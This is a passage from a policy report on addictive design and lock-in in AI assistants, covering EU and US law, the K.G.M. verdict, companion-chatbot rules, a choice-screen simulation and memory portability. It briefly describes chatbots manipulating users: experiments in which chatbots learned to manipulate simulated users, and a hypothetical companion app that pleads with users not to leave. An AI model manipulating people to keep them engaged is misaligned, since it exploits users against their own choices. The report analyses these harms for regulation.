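Patrick Grady of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, criticizes the proposal from the other direction. In ITIF (2026), he calls addictive design a "made-up category", says no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction, and asks whether the definition would also cover books and television. Anderson and Wood's survey of Instagram users gives some support to his point about addiction, since few of them showed signs of it. But people can reasonably want to turn off a feature without having a disorder. Grady's objection is more persuasive when applied to the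 word "excessive". Usage records cannot show where excess begins, because one person may open an assistant ten times a day for work and another may regret opening it twice.

### What EU law already covers

Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the European Commission that existing law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They were referring partly to the Digital Services Act, whose Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. That article applies only to online platforms, which publish material from their users or let traders sell through them. It also excludes practices that fall under the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law. It may cover an assistant inside a large online marketplace, but it may not cover a companion app that only holds private conversations.

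The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to people's mental wellbeing. In February 2026, the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had breached these duties through its endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, a criticism that would also apply to many chatbots' break reminders. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is also examining Snapchat's design.

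In an earlier case, TikTok agreed in 2024 to withdraw from the EU a programme that gave people points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission had opened proceedings over the programme's possible addictive effects, and TikTok's commitment not to bring it back became legally binding. Replika similarly rewards daily logins with Coins and Gems, but it is much smaller than the platforms these duties cover.

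Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, applies to AI systems of any size. Its ban on manipulation has four parts, and a regulator must establish all of them:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
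3. Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

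The word "effect" in the second part means that a company can break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. But the first part still requires a manipulative technique, which an honest grocery list does not involve. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users. If a chatbot similarly learned its pleas because they kept people talking, and nobody wrote them, the company could argue that the technique was not purposeful.

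### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In the United States, the most important test of liability for design has been a lawsuit in Los Angeles by a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. She accused Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, of addicting her as a child through features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. 张 reports that at times in her teens she spent up to 16 hours a day on social media. She testified that beauty filters and recommended content had made her more insecure about her looks, and that she later had body dysmorphia, depression and suicidal thoughts.

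The plaintiff's lawyers focused on design because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They showed the jury an internal Meta document from 2015 that discussed using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain them. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes, including her family life. Google argued that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media.

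In March 2026, the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punitive damages. Both said they would appeal. The verdict does not bind other courts, and the sum is tiny for companies of this size. But four states, including California and Colorado, are seeking $1.4 trillion from Meta over similar allegations. Clay Calvert, a media law specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told reporters that a series of similar verdicts would force companies to rethink their designs.

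Much of this reasoning could also apply to chatbots. Notifications and streaks are design choices in any app, and a chatbot's developer cannot easily blame another user for what the chatbot writes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

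The reasoning is much weaker for adults who lose only money or time. K.G.M. had been a child, had suffered serious psychological harm, and had documents suggesting that Meta knew what it was doing. A family that overpays for coffee can show none of this. American courts also generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and few people would sue over £104 a year.

### Laws on companion chatbots

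Some newer laws deal directly with chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. People harmed by a violation can sue. An early version of the bill would also have required operators to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. It does not require them to suggest a break.

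Like ChatGPT's break reminders, the three-hourly ones would miss people who use an app often but briefly.

China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or creating dependence, and from obstructing people who want to leave an emotional companionship service. The ban on obstruction is easier to check, because an inspector can try to leave and see whether the service obstructs them. To enforce the ban on design goals, the regulator would need to know why the company made its choices.

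### Two cases

Suppose a companion app answers every goodbye by saying it will be lonely and asking the user to stay. Suppose also that a grocery agent fills a family's weekly order honestly, takes no money from sellers and stops as soon as anyone asks. After a year, 12% of the products it buys are ones the family would drop if it started again from an empty cart. The table compares what each kind of rule could do.

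| Legal route | Companion app that pleads | Grocery agent that entrenches purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on named features | Works if the list covers pleading | No feature to name |
| Off switch | Helps users who find it and want to use it | Helps little, since the family can already stop |
| General ban on manipulation | The most promising route | Possible in theory, with strong evidence |
| Negligence | Possible if a user suffers serious harm | Very unlikely, since the loss is small and financial |
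| Companion-chatbot law | Reminders in California and New York; China's draft bars obstruction | Does not apply |
| Duty to test and disclose | Shows how many people stay because of the plea | Could reveal a problem the family has not noticed |

The Digital Fairness Act's blacklist might already cover the companion app, because pleading with users to stay is an attempt to make them reverse a decision to leave. But the blacklist requires repeated attempts, and the company could argue that the app asks only once per conversation, even though a user who says goodbye every night would hear the plea 365 times a year. Article 10's general prohibition avoids this argument, since a regulator could consider how the plea affects whether people stay.

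The AI Act might apply too, but the regulator would have to prove significant harm. Ten unwanted minutes of use a night would probably not be enough. The case would be stronger for a user who lost sleep for months or withdrew from friends, particularly if the app's provider had reason to know the user was vulnerable.

The only prohibition that could plausibly apply to the grocery agent is the part of Article 10 about designs that "otherwise materially distort" economic behaviour. A regulator could argue that the filled cart leads families to buy things they would not have chosen. The company would reply that the cart saves every family time and each can edit it in seconds. A court would probably side with the company unless the regulator could show that the effect was large and that the company knew a simple change would reduce it.

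Unintended effects are hard to regulate because the feature that causes the harm often provides the benefit too. Users would lose almost nothing if regulators banned the plea, but banning automatic orders would also take them from the families they serve well. The harm also tends to be small for each person and invisible without a comparison, so hardly anyone complains. Proving that a company intended to build habits may bring larger penalties but would not help identify which families are buying food they no longer want.

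### Required experiments and access to data

A law requiring companies to test their features could reveal these effects. A large service would have to withhold a feature, such as the plea or the pre-filled cart, from a random group of users and follow them for several months. It would report purchases, return visits, and whether people were satisfied with what they had bought and how they had spent their time. A regulator would approve which outcomes to measure beforehand, so that the company could not choose the flattering ones afterwards.

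The group has to include enough of the people most at risk to measure the effect on them. Suppose a service with a million users withholds a feature from 1% of them, and about half of its users normally return each week. With 10,000 people in the group, the company could measure the feature's average effect on the share who return each week to within about 1 percentage point, at 95% confidence. If 2% of users are especially vulnerable, the group would include only about 200 of them, and the estimate for those users would be accurate only to within about 7 points. The law should require larger samples of vulnerable people, provided the company can identify them without collecting sensitive data it would not otherwise hold.

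The DSA gives approved researchers a way to request internal data from designated platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. Extending this to assistants would let outsiders check a company's claims and look for harms it had not considered. But a researcher could not have told from records alone whether Ana opened her assistant from habit or to check the traffic. Researchers would learn more if they could also propose experiments for the company to run, or see the results of past ones. Many companies routinely compare versions of their products on random groups of users, so a duty to keep those results and disclose them on request would cost much less than a new programme of tests.

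A company with no legal duty to test how its features affect users has a reason not to. Once it has measured that a feature keeps vulnerable people from leaving, it can no longer claim that the effect was unforeseeable, and its report may become evidence in a negligence case. Mandatory testing would remove this incentive. It would also put a heavy burden on small firms, so a law could start with services above a certain number of users and with features that act repeatedly without a fresh request, such as scheduled messages and standing orders. The first required test for the grocery agent could be to start with an empty cart, after which the company would have to justify continuing to add yoghurt automatically.

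## Policy on defaults, switching and moving data

A grocery agent could pass every test of its design and still keep a family that would be better off with another, because it came with the phone or because it knows everyone's allergies. Governments have five main tools for this kind of lock-in:

- A choice screen asks people which product they want instead of setting one up for them.
- Limits on paid defaults restrict what a company can pay phone makers and browser developers to put its product first.
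- A trial period has people use an alternative before they choose.
- Access rules let competing assistants use the same functions of a phone as the assistant that came with it.
- Portability lets people take their memory, preferences and standing instructions to another company.

### Five policies in a simulated search market

Allcott and colleagues used the model from their search engine experiment to simulate policies for search on American desktop computers, counting only Google and Bing. The last column of the table gives the average change in consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

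| Policy | Google's share | Change per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | 87.6% | 7 cents better off |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | 1 cent better off |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | $72.93 worse off |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | 6 cents better off |
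| Choice screen for users of every browser | 89.1% | $5.47 better off |

The choice screen in Chrome adds only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share, because most people who see it already believe Google is better and nothing on the screen gives them reason to change their minds. Google's share in Europe likewise fell by less than two percentage points after the EU required choice screens, the researchers write on ProMarket.

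Sharing data has an even smaller effect. The researchers estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%, and most Google users wouldn't notice the improvement because they don't use Bing.

Making Bing the default adds 39 points to its share, but partly by trapping people. Bing's share among Chrome users becomes

share = φ + (1 − φ) · S(q + c)

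φ is the share of people who never reconsider their choice, about 34%. All of them stay with Bing, including those who strongly prefer Google. S(q + c) is the share of everyone else who stay, where q is how much better Bing is than Google once people have used it (usually negative) and c is the cost of switching back. People who prefer Google but never reconsider account for most of the $73 loss. The figure is uncertain because the researchers assumed nobody's preference was worth more than $25. When they raised that limit to $50, the loss grew to about $110.

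Adding a choice screen after two weeks frees the trapped users, who by then have also tried Bing. Chrome users lose value at a rate of $83.75 a year while Bing is the default, then gain 61 cents a year from making an informed choice. The researchers assume that people replace their computers every six years, or 312 weeks, and go through the process again each time. The average yearly effect is therefore

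(2 × −$83.75 + 310 × $0.61) / 312 ≈ $0.07

The 6 cents in the table also includes users of Microsoft's Edge browser, whom this policy does not affect. If people replaced their computers every three years, Chrome users would lose about 47 cents a year instead, still very little for a policy that moves 15% of the market.

The last row of the table shows why market share is a poor measure of whether a choice screen helps people. Extending the screen to Edge, where Bing is the default, slightly raises Google's share but makes Edge users about $42 a year better off on average, because many of them prefer Google. That figure is rough, since few of the experiment's participants started with Bing. It still suggests that choice screens help most on devices whose default product is unpopular.

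### Why assistants may respond differently

The simulation covers two products on desktop computers and assumes that neither company responds to the policy. Allcott and colleagues note that switching may be harder on phones. When they replaced learning with habit in their model, the delayed choice screen was slightly less valuable if getting used to one search engine made the other less pleasant to use.

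Memory is a bigger problem for anyone applying these results to assistants. People can see most of what a new search engine offers within two weeks, but an assistant may need months to learn a family's tastes, health problems and budget. A two-week trial would compare a new assistant that has little information about the family with one that has a year's worth.

A longer trial would give the new assistant a fairer chance but would be harder on people who dislike it. With the search study's values, a 13-week trial would leave Chrome users about $2.90 a year worse off, while a two-week trial would leave them 7 cents better off. The trial assistant would also learn about the family during those 13 weeks, which would give them a new reason to keep it when the choice screen appeared.

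Portability could solve both problems. If the family could copy their allergies and preferences into the new assistant on the first day, two weeks might be long enough to judge it. If they could also take anything it had learned with them when they left, the trial would not tie them to it.

Regulators would also have to decide which assistant gets the trial, since there are more than two. Assigning one at random to each new phone would be fairer than auctioning the trial, and it would show how much people's later choices depend on which assistant they used first.

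### Google's defaults in the United States

In August 2024, a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, mainly through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. Google paid more than $26 billion a year for these defaults. Judge Amit Mehta's remedies also covered AI chatbots, so that Google could not repeat with Gemini what it had done with search.

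The *Final Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia bars Google from requiring phone makers to install Gemini to get its app store, Maps or any other Google app. Google also may not pay them to keep competing chatbots off their devices. It may still pay to make Gemini the default, but each contract must end within a year, and payment for one default cannot depend on getting another. For example, Google could pay Apple to use Gemini in Siri, but not on the condition that Apple also use Google in Safari. Apple must stay free to promote other chatbots.

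Google had proposed longer contracts that its partners could leave once a year. Mehta rejected this in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), partly because partners had usually renewed "without genuine consideration of an alternative". They probably renewed for different reasons than a parent who forgets a grocery order, since Google paid them very well to stay. But the remedy is the same as an expiry date on a standing instruction. With a fixed end date, both sides have to decide again and competitors know when to bid, whereas a right to leave helps only those who use it.

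The judgment leaves several gaps. It covers AI products only if answering general questions is one of their main functions, so it probably would not apply to a Google agent that only reordered groceries. The court also declined to order choice screens or bar Google from favouring its own products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google can therefore still put Gemini first on its own phones.

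Mehta also refused to ban all payments for defaults. He reasoned that phone makers, carriers and small browser developers would lose income, and that phones might become more expensive. In an appeal brief filed in October, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) argues that he should first have asked whether competition could recover without a ban. It warns that AI products may lose their chance to challenge Google while Google can still outbid everyone.

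The simulation gives some support to each side. Allcott and colleagues expect that a payment ban would probably lead Bing to buy the defaults, the outcome that costs people $73 a year. However, phone makers might keep Google without payment because their customers like it, and little would change. The simulation also leaves out the Justice Department's main concern, whether competitors will invest in better products over the next decade. On the study's evidence, a ban would work best with a choice screen a few weeks after people start using the new default, but the court ordered neither a ban nor a choice screen.

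The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026 and last for six years. Google must also share search data with qualified competitors, which can include chatbot companies. This could help a chatbot without its own search index more than it would help Bing. By May, Google had not had to share any data because the committee overseeing the process had not settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google is appealing against the ruling. Google and the Justice Department have jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

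### Opening Android to other assistants

The EU has concentrated on access. Under its Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, Google must give competitors the same access to Android's functions as its own services have. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified how this requirement applies to AI assistants.

The decision covers 11 functions, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). People will be able to open a competing assistant by holding down the home button or saying its wake word. With their consent, the assistant will be able to read the screen, act inside other apps and keep working while the phone is idle. Android currently reserves many of these abilities almost entirely for Gemini. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices.

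Google must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027. It has another year to let people use several assistants by voice, each with its own wake word. An assistant can get access without being the phone's default, so someone could use one for shopping and another for directions. But phone makers can still choose which assistant is preset and charge for that position. The decision will therefore help people who want a different assistant more than those who have never considered one.

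Access also creates security risks. An assistant that can operate other apps could read private messages or spend money, so the Commission allows Google to restrict five of the functions to assistants that pass certification. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that these five are among the most valuable to a competitor, and that Google will define the detailed criteria and approve any outside certifier. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a platform must not have discretion over which competitors get access.

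Some check is reasonable for software with this much power over a phone. But Google has an interest in being slow or strict with Gemini's competitors, so a certifier that Google did not choose and could not dismiss would be more credible. The rules do limit delay by requiring an answer to each application within four weeks. Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September to annul the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

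BTW Media reports that a second decision, also from 16 July, requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines and with chatbots that have search functions.

More competition may not weaken people's habits. The 11 functions include suggestions the user didn't ask for, and the Commission's examples include an assistant that orders restaurant food when the user just says "as usual". Opening these functions gives people more assistants to choose from, but it also lets more companies prompt people at regular times and repeat their past orders.

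### What people can take with them

People can already move some of the information an assistant stores about them. Claude can import memory from other assistants and export its own, and imports are available on free and paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*. Gemini can import memory and full chat histories from ChatGPT and Claude, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The user downloads the chats from the old service and uploads them to Gemini, which may take up to a day.

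Moving an assistant's memory is cruder than moving contacts between phones. In Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, the user copies a prompt from Claude into ChatGPT, which summarizes what it remembers. The user then pastes the summary into Claude. Engadget recommends a slower ChatGPT setting for a more thorough summary, so what Claude receives depends partly on how well ChatGPT describes the user.

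The title of that guide overstates what the import can do. Anthropic calls the import experimental, and Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, according to the software vendor Hjarni. A family's grocery order depends most on those details. A parent who assumes that everything has moved could let the new assistant order food containing nuts for a child with a nut allergy, so entering allergies by hand is safer.

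A summary also cannot recreate a standing instruction. It may record that the family orders groceries every Sunday, but the parent would still have to set up the schedule, spending limit, payment method and shop account again. Repeating this setup may be the biggest obstacle to switching for people who use an assistant mainly to carry out tasks.

European data protection law gives people a right to get a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided to a company and to pass it to another company. This right is less useful for conclusions the company has drawn about them, which make up much of an assistant's memory. A stronger right would also cover those conclusions and users' standing instructions, and would require a common format with separate fields for items such as allergies, regular orders and spending limits. The new assistant could then list anything it failed to import.

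### The costs of moving

An exported memory can put someone's health, finances and relationships into a single document. Anyone who gets into the account could copy it within minutes, and a fraudulent assistant could invite people to upload theirs. As Hjarni points out, ChatGPT also keeps its own memory after the transfer, so two companies hold the information unless the user deletes one copy.

Companies could reduce these risks by checking users' identity before an export, letting them remove entries, and offering to delete the original after the transfer. But each extra step makes leaving harder, and a company could use security as an excuse to delay exports and keep its customers. Regulators could set a time limit for exports, as the Commission did for certifying assistants.

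An import can also carry an old habit into a new product. If the household in the earlier coffee example moves its purchase history, the new assistant will start with a 92% preference for one brand, although the old assistant's suggestions produced much of it. Exports should label what the user said, what the software inferred, and which purchases followed a suggestion or happened automatically. The new assistant could then give the last two kinds less weight.

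People may sometimes be better off leaving most of their history behind when they switch assistants. Starting with an empty order list, like moving house, gives them a chance to change their habits. The parent could transfer the allergies, address and budget but not the weekly order, and then choose the food again.

Without that choice, changing assistants may not change the family's habits. A competing service could import the old order, send its own message at six on Sunday and deliver the same cereal, and a regulator would still count the switch as successful.
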